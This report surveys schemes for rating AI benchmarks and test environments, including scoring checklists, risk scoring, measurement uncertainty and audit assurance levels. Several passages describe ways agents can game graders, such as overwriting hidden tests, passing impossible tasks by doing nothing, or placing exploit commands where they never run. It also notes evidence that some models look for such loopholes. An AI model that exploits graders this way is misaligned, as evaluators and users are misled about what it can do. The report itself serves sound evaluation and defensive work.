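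A benchmark gets 15 points for each practice it fully meets, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if the developers mention the practice without following it, and 0 otherwise. At least two of the scheme's authors rated each benchmark separately, using only its developers' papers, websites and code, and then agreed on a score. They consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and 14 had no repeated tests on the same model and no reported statistical uncertainty. MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, scored lowest, at 5.5. GPQA, the set of science questions that includes GPQA-Diamond, scored 11.0.

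A benchmark can average 10 and still have serious gaps. One that fully met ten of the 14 design practices and ignored the other four would average 10.7, even if one of those four was validating the automatic grader. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that every practice counts equally, so naming a contact person earns as many points as validating the grader. They did not assess construct validity, because that would take experts in each benchmark's subject, and they describe their checklist as minimum quality assurance. A high score therefore means that the developers followed and documented good practice, but not that the grader judges answers correctly.

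Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, has a similar scheme with fewer criteria. *Classifying and rating AI benchmarks* (Shiraishi) describes a student project that used criteria from an MLCommons team to give benchmarks five scores from 0 to 10. The scores cover the problem specification, the data, the performance measures, the reference solution (at least one model with published results) and the instructions for reproducing those results.

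A language model first rated more than 60 benchmarks. Shiraishi then checked the ratings by hand, starting with the highest, and found most of those checked too lenient, especially on reproducibility. Overrated benchmarks collect at the top of a ranking, so the remaining ratings may be less lenient.

None of the five criteria covers contamination, the correctness of the answer key or deployment fidelity. SWE-bench Verified would probably do well against them, since its tasks and code are public, its score is a simple count and many models have published results. Yet at least 16% of its tasks have serious flaws, and models have seen some of the fixes.

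### Scoring the risk of a wrong conclusion

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, a scheme adapted from a method that NIST uses to assess information security risks. BenchRisk lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it, along with 196 precautions. It scores benchmarks separately on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. Longevity is how well a benchmark holds up as developers train on its tasks or tune their models to it.

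Each kind of failure has a severity *s* between 0 and 1. McGregor and colleagues assume that the failure will happen unless the benchmark's developers have taken precautions. If precaution *i* reduces the likelihood by a share *l*<sub>*i*</sub> and the severity by a share *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, the benchmark earns

$$s\left[1 - \prod_i (1 - l_i)(1 - v_i)\right]$$

points. For example, a company that can run a benchmark as often as it likes can keep adjusting its model until the score rises. This failure has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such testing, which McGregor and colleagues estimate reduces the likelihood by 70%, so it earns 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56 points. Another precaution that halved the remaining likelihood would raise this to 0.68. They add up the points for each of the five scores and convert the total to a scale on which 100 means that the developers have dealt with every known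 risk.

AILuminate came first among 26 benchmarks with an average of 74. The private version of ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark that preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games, came second with 61. GPQA got 43 and MMLU 40. Experts estimated the severities and reductions rather than deriving them from measured errors, so AILuminate's 74 doesn't mean that 74% of its verdicts are correct. Most benchmarks did worst on longevity, often because their creators had published the questions.

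AILuminate had an advantage, because at least one BenchRisk author also co-wrote it. The BenchRisk team also drew part of its list of failures from problems that came up during the development of AILuminate and its predecessor. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, contains an early version of the questionnaire. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that working in this order probably biased the scores, partly in favour of the benchmarks they examined first.

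Five of the paper's authors separately rated BBQ, a test of social bias, to see whether raters agree. They gave the same answer on 117 of the 196 precautions, or 60%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. Disagreements came mostly from mistakes and from questions that required subjective judgment.

McGregor and colleagues want benchmark developers to fill in the questionnaire themselves in future, and will not ask for proof. They argue that a research paper is no stronger evidence than a direct statement from the same people. That is reasonable, but developers can report only the faults they know about, so a certifier could not rely on a paper or a statement alone.

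### Testing the environment itself

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used experiments to look for unknown faults. Its Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for benchmarks in which a model uses tools to complete a task. The checklist has 43 items, according to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, and draws on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and the researchers' own experience.

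Ten items concern task validity, which requires that a model can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Twenty concern outcome validity, which requires that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the model completed the task. The other 13 concern reporting. A benchmark gets one point for each item it meets, and its score for each part is the average over the items that apply.

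Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Experiments on five of them showed how far a flaw could move a score:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Possible error in scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service), airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the tasks that are impossible by design | 38 points too high |
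| SWE-Lancer (software development) | Models can overwrite the hidden tests | 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs differ in their values but not in their shape or memory layout | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader accepts irrelevant additions and some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (desktop computers), Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

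The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show how much an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw, not the size of the error in any published score. Still, the agent that did nothing on τ-bench outscored one based on GPT-4o, which completed 35% of the airline tasks. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that some models will look for such loopholes. The errors in KernelBench and OSWorld are more direct evidence because they affected the work of real AI systems.

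The checklist's score does not reflect the size of these errors. Keeping the answers out of the model's reach is one of the ten items on task validity, so an environment that failed only this item would still score 90% on task validity, even if it let a model replace the tests, as SWE-Lancer did.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench. In one attack, the agent sends a database a command that makes it pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of a query that would never run. Another attack required the agent to make a website contact a forbidden server. Every trial run passed, and the team discovered that agents could contact the server themselves. The repairs removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points in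 agents' scores.

Checks like these can find wrong work that a grader accepts. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. OpenAI's audit would have missed many of these false passes because it started from failures.

The checklist recommends freezing the environment when the benchmark comes out. This would have kept OSWorld's Chrome tasks working, but it can also make a test less realistic, because a frozen copy of a website gradually becomes less like the sites people use.

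### Labels, warnings and advice

Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" next to its name on the results page, so anyone who looks up a score there also sees the warning. A separate database of ratings can't ensure that. But neither the results page nor Epoch AI's overview of its benchmarks defines the label or gives criteria for it, and the results page still gives the old error estimate of 5% to 10%. Readers therefore can't tell which flaw led to the label, or whether a 5-point gap between two models is still meaningful.

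*Evaluation Cards* takes the opposite approach, with specific warnings but no grades. Its software collects published results and shows four things about them:

- whether the evaluator reported the basic settings needed to repeat the test
- how much of the benchmark's documentation is available
- whether the score came from the model's developer or an outsider
- whether scores from different set-ups or evaluators differ by more than 5%.

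The collection covers 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported a result for the same model and benchmark. In these cases, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

Unpublished settings can make it hard to explain why two evaluators report different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes the settings differed, but notes that evaluators often don't publish their prompts and settings, which makes the exact cause of such gaps hard to find.

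The collection's figures on documentation are harder to interpret. The median benchmark has a completeness score of 10.7%, or 3 of the 28 fields. But the software takes its benchmark descriptions from another database, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching entry there. So the median benchmark probably has no entry, and its developers may have published the missing information elsewhere.

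The warning about differing scores also needs care, because it can appear when neither evaluator has made a mistake. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than 5%. As the paper acknowledges, this threshold doesn't account for chance. Runs with identical settings can differ by that much, as they did in Epoch AI's tests of gpt-oss.

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The network is made up of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments, reading transcripts for signs of cheating, and reporting any remarks a model makes about being tested. The scoring method should always be the same for every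 model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to measure the most each model can do.

The network also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another, because the adjustments may suit only the tasks they were made on. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final result as a starting point. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, that is 100 to 150, which would raise the 95% margin of error for a score of 60% from about 4 points to between 8 and 10. According to the document, the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with a small benchmark may want to reserve a larger share.

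The document does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out tests of agents, such as SWE-bench, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. For agent tests, it refers evaluators to other guides, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

### Opposite marks for private tasks

The Fermilab rubric gives a benchmark with closed data only 1 or 2 out of 10 for its data, whereas BenchRisk awards points for keeping the tasks private. On BenchRisk, the private version of ARC-AGI scores 52 for longevity and the public version scores 9, although they score the same for comprehensiveness and consistency. The Fermilab rubric would rate the public version higher for its data.

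Each mark suits a different claim. A researcher needs to see the tasks to repeat an experiment or look for errors in the answer key. A buyer who wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar problems needs tasks that the developer could not have trained on, but keeping tasks private also hides their faults, as it did with FrontierMath.

BetterBench gives points for making tasks accessible and for encrypting them or adding a unique marker so that model developers can remove them from training data. Reuel and colleagues point out that a benchmark's creators can't force anyone to use the marker. Because all the points go into the same average, a benchmark can make up for weak protection against contamination with good instructions.

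### What the ratings leave out

| Scheme | Separate grades per claim | States the size of the error | What the rater examines | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | No, one score per stage of development | No | Developers' papers, websites and code | No |
| Fermilab rubric | No, one mark per criterion | No | Published information | No, but records when a benchmark retires |
| Epoch AI's label | No | Not in the label, but the page estimates the share of faulty tasks | Not stated | No |
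| *Evaluation Cards* | No grades | No, only differences between reported scores | Published results and descriptions | No |
| Network's best practice | No grades | No, but asks evaluators to report uncertainty | Evaluators check their own tests | No |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | No, one score each for tasks, outcomes and reporting | For some flaws | Documents, code and experiments | No |
| BenchRisk | No, one score per kind of risk | No | Public documents or developers' statements | No |

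Weather services give a site a separate class for each kind of measurement. BenchRisk's five scores are the nearest equivalent, but each describes a kind of weakness rather than a use. So someone comparing two models would see the same five numbers as someone checking whether a model is safe for a particular product.

Old ratings can also mislead. The BetterBench and BenchRisk teams invite corrections and plan to update their ratings, but they set no date when a rating expires if it hasn't been updated. OSWorld's Chrome tasks became faulty because outside websites changed, so a benchmark needs new checks even if its developers haven't changed it.

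### Do higher ratings go with more accurate scores?

Researchers have checked the siting classes against temperature records. The papers introducing the AI schemes report no comparable test of whether higher-rated benchmarks produce more accurate scores, though others may have run one.

McGregor and colleagues compared their BenchRisk scores with BetterBench's and found no significant relationship. GPQA, for example, has twice MMLU's score in BetterBench, but the two benchmarks' BenchRisk averages are only 3 points apart. If both schemes measured accuracy well, their ratings should agree more. But the comparison covered at most 26 benchmarks, so a correlation below about 0.39 would not have been statistically significant. McGregor and colleagues attribute the result to the schemes' different aims, since BetterBench does not assume that developers will try to exploit a benchmark or that users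 will skip its documentation.

They also looked at how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks after release. Scores on the private version of ARC-AGI, which has a high longevity rating, rose slowly between 2019 and mid-2024, while scores on the others rose faster. This fits the rating, but the puzzles may simply have been harder for the models of the time. McGregor and colleagues consider seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion from. A slow rise in scores also doesn't prove that the scores were accurate.

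The experiments by Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for individual checks, but not for overall ratings. When they repaired the faults that the checklist had helped them find in CVE-Bench, the scores changed substantially. They did not test whether a benchmark that meets 80% of the checklist's items has smaller errors than one that meets 60%.

A direct test would compare the ratings of many benchmarks with the share of answers that each one's grader misjudges. So far, few benchmarks have both a rating and a thorough audit. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath are not among the 26 benchmarks in BenchRisk. GSM8K is, with a correctness score of 41 out of 100, but its error rate is uncertain because reviewers have found very different shares of faulty questions.

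## How can separate findings be combined into one grade?

In 2019, three Google researchers proposed that anyone who reports a benchmark score should also state how finely the benchmark can measure. Grading a whole environment takes more, because the environment may have several faults that push the score in different directions. Averaging the findings can make a decisive fault look minor. Using the worst finding that bears on a particular claim is safer, but the resulting grade applies only to that claim.

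### Benchmarks as instruments

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, point out that scientists report a length or a mass along with the instrument's precision and resolution. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree, and resolution is the smallest difference the instrument can detect. They want the same information for benchmarks. They also count any change in the measuring procedure, such as new instructions to raters, as a new instrument. By that standard, a certificate for one version of an environment would not cover the next.

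Their example is WS353, a set of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 10. An AI system scores well if it ranks the pairs in nearly the same order as the average ratings. But the raters often disagreed. For "precedent" and "antecedent", some gave 9.5 and others 0.

To find the resolution, the researchers showed people two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more alike. The answers matched the original ratings 95% of the time only when those ratings differed by at least 1.8 points. Only 54% of possible comparisons between WS353 pairs involve a difference that large.

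Four systems had published scores between 0.739 and 0.841 on the WS353 benchmark. Welty and colleagues scored each system against each rater separately and found no statistically significant difference between any two systems. They concluded that WS353 can't distinguish the four, which probably goes too far. Their figures match a test that assumes a different group of raters for each system, but they scored all four against the same raters. Comparing the systems rater by rater could have detected smaller differences. The systems also kept the same order when the researchers collected the ratings twice more. However, the scores changed a lot, and the lowest score on the original ratings was higher than the highest score on one of the new sets.

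*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers, says that evaluators still almost never report resolution. If judges differ in which systems they favour, adding judges reduces the resulting error, but adding questions doesn't, just as adding tasks doesn't make up for testing in too few harnesses.

Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, consider a measurement incomplete unless its uncertainty is stated (*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*). Physical laboratories keep that uncertainty small by calibrating their instruments against recognised standards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found few safety benchmarks that attempt anything similar. One exception is MEDFAIR, which links its fairness scores to established measures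 of clinical performance.

Web searches in October 2026 found no published attempt to apply the weather services' siting classes to AI evaluation, so the comparison is this report's own.

### Averages, worst classes and weakest links

Suppose an inspector uses the weather services' scale, where 1 is best and 5 is worst, and gives an environment 1 for contamination, 3 for tooling and 4 for deployment fidelity. The average is about 2.7, which looks acceptable. An environment with grades of 2, 3 and 3 has the same average but no serious fault. A buyer can't tell from the average that the first environment is poor evidence of how a system will perform in deployment.

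Averaging also treats classes as amounts. For thermometers, classes 3, 4 and 5 stand for added uncertainties of up to 1, 2 and 5 °C. Two class 4 sites have the same average class as a class 3 site and a class 5 site, but the average added uncertainty is up to 2 °C for the first pair and up to 3 °C for the second. BetterBench and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist average points only within each part of the assessment, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

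Under the worst-class rule, which WMO offers for an overall site number, the environment gets a 4. The serious fault now sets the grade, but it also counts against claims it doesn't affect. The rule also becomes harsher as inspectors check more aspects. If an environment has a 20% chance of a 4 or 5 on each of ten independent aspects, its chance of an overall 4 or 5 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Most environments would then get a poor grade, so the grades would do little to help anyone choose between them.

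Singh and colleagues avoid this by counting only the aspects that matter to the claim. They grade evidence in words because numbers would suggest more precision than it has:

- **Strong** evidence is documented, measured and open to review.
- **Moderate** evidence is plausible, but someone still has to complete its validation.
- **Weak** evidence is partial or indirect.
- **Absent** means that the necessary evidence doesn't exist.

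The grade for a claim *D* is then

$$E(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d),$$

where *e*(*d*) is the grade for aspect *d*, and Rel(*D*) is the set of aspects whose failure would be enough to invalidate the claim. Engineers use the same reasoning for a chain of parts that all have to work. Improving any aspect other than the weakest one leaves the grade unchanged.

They apply the rule to three cases. The first is a claim that a self-driving program is ready for city streets because it does well in the CARLA simulator. The simulator gives evaluators strong control over traffic and weather, but the evidence on timing and on transfer to real roads is Weak, so the claim is also Weak, and more successful simulated journeys would not change that. In the second case, a program detects attacks on a small working water-treatment plant. Six aspects of that environment are Strong, but the claim that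 the program would protect other plants is Weak because the evidence comes from one plant and a fixed set of attacks. In the third case, an AI agent does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, which use simulated websites and tools. The claim that it can safely act on a user's real accounts is graded Absent because nothing in those tests has real consequences.

The combined grade depends heavily on which aspects count as necessary. Singh and colleagues take these from a safety standard where one applies, such as those for road vehicles. No such standard exists yet for AI agents that use tools, so they rely on an analysis of possible threats and accept that the verdict is easier to dispute. In their driving example, they grade the simulator Strong for checking whether a new version of the program does worse than the old one. But this check also seems to require reproducible runs, and they grade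 the simulator only Moderate on reproducibility, so their rule would lower the combined grade to Moderate.

Specialists in the credibility of simulations considered and rejected a rule of this kind, preferring to report each score separately. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that readers who get only separate scores will combine them in whatever way favours the claim. A certifier can meet both concerns by publishing the grade for the claim along with the separate grades it combines.

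Singh and colleagues' rule can be too generous when several necessary conditions are in doubt, though they call it conservative. Suppose a claim requires three conditions, and each has an 80% chance of holding. The minimum is 80%, but if the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 0.8³, or 51%. Depending on how the conditions are related, that chance could be from 40% to 80%, so the minimum is the most favourable possibility. Although the grades aren't probabilities, three Moderate findings should still concern a certifier more than a single one does.

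If nobody has checked an aspect, a certifier should write "unknown" rather than give it the worst grade. Under the weakest-link rule, unclear evidence supports a claim no better than absent evidence, so the claim is unsupported either way. But with "unknown", readers can see that the aspect still needs to be checked, not that it has a known fault to repair. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) similarly argues against entering any number, even a low one, for an unassessed layer in a formula that combines the validity of an evaluation's successive layers. It counts SWE-bench's grading as unassessed because the formula doesn't yet cover whether fixed tests capture the intended ability.

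### One environment, several grades

The direction of an error matters as much as its size. Contamination usually raises a capability score, and missing tools usually lower it. Someone who claims that a model can do *at least* this well has to rule out errors that raise the score. Someone who claims that it can do *no more* than this has to rule out errors that lower it. The environment with grades of 1, 3 and 4 therefore gets a different grade for each claim:

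| Claim | Relevant aspects | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do at least this well on such tasks | Contamination | 1 |
| The model can do no better than this on such tasks | Tooling | 3 |
| The model will do about this well in deployment | All three | 4 |

This assumes that the grader works and that each fault shifts the score in its usual direction. An inspector has to check the direction in each case, because web access, for example, can also raise a score.

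The difference matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score may lead people to conclude that a model is safe. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's capability test gives a lower bound, because other people may get more out of the model with better tools and prompts. However, a score is a lower bound only if nothing has inflated it. The paper recommends that developers publish the test conditions along with the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes a similar point about academic papers, and treats a capability claim that omits these conditions as a claim about a testing configuration.

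The same results can also support one comparison but not another. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) recalculates results from AgentDojo, which measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed. Under the published counting method, attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 in 1.1% of cases, Gemini 2.0 in 20.8% and GPT-4o-mini in 27.2%. Under a documented but disputed alternative, the rates were 1.3%, 32.0% and 19.7%. Claude had the lowest rate both times, while the other two changed places. A certifier could therefore support the claim that Claude did best, but would have to settle the dispute over counting before certifying the full ranking.

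Qin and Tong write the set of possible answers to a question *q* as

$$\mathcal{I}_q(D, \mathcal{F}) = \{q(V(f; D)) : f \in \mathcal{F}\},$$

where *D* is the recorded evidence, 𝓕 is the set of acceptable ways to score it, and *V*(*f*; *D*) is the result of scoring it in way *f*. If every acceptable method gives the same answer, the set has one member and the evidence settles the question. They chose AgentDojo deliberately, so its stable winner may not be typical. In all three of the randomly selected evaluations that they could analyse fully, different scoring methods produced different winners.

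Sometimes no way of combining the evidence can support a decision. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calls a benchmark complete for a claim if candidates with the same evidence always require the same action. In symbols, there has to be a rule *φ* such that

$$D = \varphi(E),$$

where *E* is the evidence about a candidate and *D* is the right action. Suppose that two models both score 60% on SWE-bench Verified, but the bank's programmers would accept most of the first model's patches and few of the second's. The bank should use only the first, yet any rule based on the score alone would treat both models alike. No average or weakest link will separate them until someone collects new evidence, for example by having programmers review a sample of patches. The paper proposes measuring how much such evidence would cost and how many doubtful cases it would resolve.

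### A worked uncertainty budget

When evaluators can estimate the size of each error, they can report a range instead of a grade. Suppose the bank wants to know what share of its own repair tasks a model would solve with good tools. This share is the measurand, the quantity the measurement is meant to determine. The model scored 60% on a benchmark. The error sizes in this example are illustrative.

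| Source | Assumed size, in points | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Contamination | Added 0 to 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Weak tools | Hid 0 to 15 | 0 | +15 |
| Differences in deployment | Up to 10 either way | −10 | +10 |
| **Result** | | **42** | **85** |

In symbols, the quantity the bank wants is

$$T = S - c + h + d,$$

where *S* is the score, *c* is the inflation from contamination, *h* is the ability that weak tools hid, and *d* is the difference that deployment makes. Contamination would add 8 points if, for example, the model had seen 20% of the tasks and this made it 40 points more likely to solve them. The range leaves out sampling error, which would add about 4 points at each end for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

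A range of 42% to 85% is wide but still useful for some decisions. If the bank needs a model that solves at least 40% of its tasks, this one qualifies, provided the assumed limits are right and sampling error is negligible. If it needs 50%, the evidence is insufficient. A claim about the benchmark's own tasks doesn't involve deployment, so its range is only 52% to 75%, which would support a claim of "at least 50%" on those tasks.

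In the budget, deployment differences account for 20 of the 43 points in the range, weak tools for 15 and contamination for 8. A trial on the bank's own code would therefore narrow the range more than another search for leaked answers.

Audits can replace some of the assumed limits with measured ones. *UniCode* (2025) gives a model for benchmarks with unreliable tasks, in which the expected score is

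$$\mu = (1 - \alpha)p + \alpha q,$$

where *α* is the share of unreliable tasks, *p* is the model's success rate on the reliable ones, and *q* is its success rate on the unreliable ones. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so *α* is 0.164. If a model scores 60% overall and nothing is known about *q*, then *p* lies between

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.164}{0.836} \approx 0.52 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.60}{0.836} \approx 0.72.$$

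The lower figure applies if the model passed every flawed task, and the upper one if it failed them all. An evaluator who has the result for each task can rescore the model on the other 418 instead of using this range. Both methods assume that those 418 tasks are sound.

### Why not add the errors in quadrature?

Laboratories would usually add such errors in quadrature, the square-root rule from the thermometer budget. To do this here, an evaluator would first replace each range with its midpoint and half its width. Contamination becomes 4 ± 4 points, weak tools 7.5 ± 7.5, and deployment 0 ± 10. The central estimate is 60 − 4 + 7.5, or 63.5, and the combined uncertainty is

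$$\sqrt{4^2 + 7.5^2 + 10^2} \approx 13.1.$$

The range shrinks to between 50% and 77%. A bank that needs 50% would now accept the model, although nobody has collected any new evidence.

The narrower range depends on two assumptions that are hard to defend here. One is that the midpoints are good estimates of the average errors. A laboratory can compare a thermometer with a reference, correct the average error and measure how much the remaining errors vary. For this benchmark, nobody has shown that 4 points of contamination is more likely than 0 or 8. The true inflation could be 8 points in every run, and repeating the test would then not bring the average closer to the truth. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that repetition reduces random error but not systematic bias, which makes a second, different kind of measurement especially valuable.

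The other assumption is that the errors are independent. For two errors with standard deviations *u*₁ and *u*₂ and a correlation of *ρ*, the combined standard deviation is

$$u = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + 2\rho u_1 u_2}.$$

Standard deviations of 7.5 and 10 combine to 12.5 if the errors are unrelated and 17.5 if they always rise and fall together. The errors in an AI evaluation often share a cause. A model that has memorized public fixes gets a higher benchmark score, but those fixes don't help with the bank's private code, so more contamination tends to come with a larger drop in deployment. If the evaluator estimated the deployment difference by comparing benchmark scores with results in real use, that estimate already includes some contamination, and subtracting both would count that contamination twice.

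*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which several language models classify the same material. Their errors may be related because the models share training data and methods, so the paper calculates bounds that hold however the errors depend on each other. Measuring the models' error rates on cases with known answers narrows the bounds. Evaluators could likewise narrow the bank's range by measuring each error separately.

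Simple ranges don't work for every kind of evidence. A safety assessment may draw on attempts to make a model misbehave, studies of its internal workings and expert opinion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests calculating the most that each source could establish, but does not resolve how to combine limits from different kinds of evidence. It recommends reporting every result with the claim it supports.

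### A sample record

A record of this kind is useful only if others can check the evidence behind it. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations from a 2026 snapshot of Inspect Evals, a large public collection. For 110 of them, they could not reconstruct a past claim from the evidence attached to it. Often the code was available, but the original outputs or the judges' decisions were missing. Rerunning the evaluation would produce new evidence but would not show whether the old claim was justified.

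Each result also has to be reported with its settings. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues at the software company EPAM, 2026) describes a testing system that blocks comparisons between values from different set-ups. In the paper's experiments, the same configuration change improved a model's classification of users' requests by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in another and made no difference in a third. Ulurmak and Kurban would also record who ran the evaluation, what access they had and how they handled conflicts of interest. They warn that merging such information into one safety score hides the reasons for the score and makes comparisons over time unreliable.

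The following example record is for a hypothetical model that solved 60% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The harness provided a command line and file-editing tools, blocked network access and removed later versions of the code. The model had one attempt per task, and the evaluator kept all transcripts, patches and test results. The grades use the four words from Singh and colleagues.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence | Unknown |
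|---|---|---|---|
| In this run, the model's patches passed the tests for 60% of the tasks | Strong | Complete records of the run | None that affects this claim |
| In this harness, it passes more tests than a model that scored 50% | Moderate | Same tasks and settings, and a gap larger than the sampling margin of about 6 points | Whether the gap would persist in repeat runs |
| It can solve at least half of the tasks without having seen the fixes | Weak | No look-ups possible during the test, but OpenAI found that other models could recall some fixes | How many fixes this model had seen, and its score on matched new tasks |
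| It can solve no more than 60% of the tasks | Absent | At least 82 tasks have serious flaws, and other harnesses may suit the model better | Its score with repaired tests and the strongest credible harness |
| Maintainers would merge its patches for 60% of the tasks | Absent | METR's maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed, though these came from older models | How maintainers would judge this model's patches |
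| It would solve 60% of the bank's repair tasks | Absent | No results on the bank's code | Its success rate there, with and without corrections from programmers |

More public tasks of the same kind would not raise the last grade. The bank could instead test the model on 100 faults that its programmers have already fixed, and have those programmers judge its patches. If the model solved 60, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way. The estimate would be rough, but it would be based on the bank's own code and standard of success.

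## Who could certify an environment, and how long would the certificate hold?

Readers of such a record have to trust whoever filled it in. Model developers, benchmark authors, paid evaluators and public institutes could all certify an environment, but each has limited access, limited skills or a stake in the result. Laboratory accreditation could show that an evaluator works carefully, but AI has no reference standard for calibrating a test. Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028, but its audit clause doesn't mention test environments. A certificate should end when the environment or the models change, which may happen well before a fixed expiry date.

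### What an accredited laboratory has to show

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. According to iTeh's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, a laboratory needs competent staff and suitable equipment. It must validate its methods, work out the uncertainty of its results and compare those results with other laboratories'. Its measurements must also be traceable to a recognised standard through an unbroken chain of comparisons. ISHN's *ISO/IEC 17025* adds that the standard covers impartiality and applies to organisations of any size, so a small evaluator could seek accreditation.

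AI evaluators could already meet much of this. They can validate a grader by running prepared solutions through it, as EnvOS does, and estimate part of the uncertainty from repeat runs. An accreditation body could check whether the evaluators' staff can run a harness properly and recognise cheating in a transcript.

AI evaluation has no counterpart to traceability. A weather service compares its thermometer with a better one in a laboratory, which was itself compared with a better one, and so on up to a national standard. Each comparison has a stated uncertainty, so the service knows how far its readings may be from the true temperature. Nobody has a model whose true ability at software repair is known, because any measurement of that ability would come from another environment with its own faults.

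A partial substitute would be an open model with fixed weights, which several laboratories could run in the same certified environment. Laboratories in other fields often judge such comparisons by the normalised error,

$$E_n = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{U_1^2 + U_2^2}},$$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their margins of error at 95% confidence. If one laboratory reports 60% and the other 64%, each with a margin of 2 points for repeat runs, *E*<sub>*n*</sub> is 4/2.83 in size, or about 1.4. A value above 1 suggests that at least one laboratory has overlooked a source of error.

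A value below 1 would show only that the laboratories agree. Two laboratories that used SWE-bench Verified's original tests could agree closely while rejecting the same correct patches. A set of patches that many experienced maintainers had judged would be closer to a reference standard, but it could calibrate only the grader and would not show how well the tasks match a bank's work.

According to a joint communiqué from ISO and two international accreditation associations, ILAC and IAF, a laboratory that meets the standard can consistently produce technically valid results. For an AI laboratory, that would mean it runs its tests properly and reports its margins of error honestly. Someone would still have to judge whether the tests suit the claim.

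### Grading confidence in an audit

A certifier's conclusions also depend on how much it could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. Each level indicates how confident the auditor is in its conclusions about a company's safety and security.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust |
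|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, some internal documents and a few interviews | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells it |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, and staff from several departments | Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it |
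| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Very little, since the audit is meant to catch determined deception |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

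These levels describe how much assurance an audit provides, not the quality of test environments or of a company's safety work. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A certifier of environments would likewise need to report its grade separately from how thoroughly it had checked. A grade of "Strong" deserves less trust if the certifier only read the developer's documents than if it ran the environment and tried to break it.

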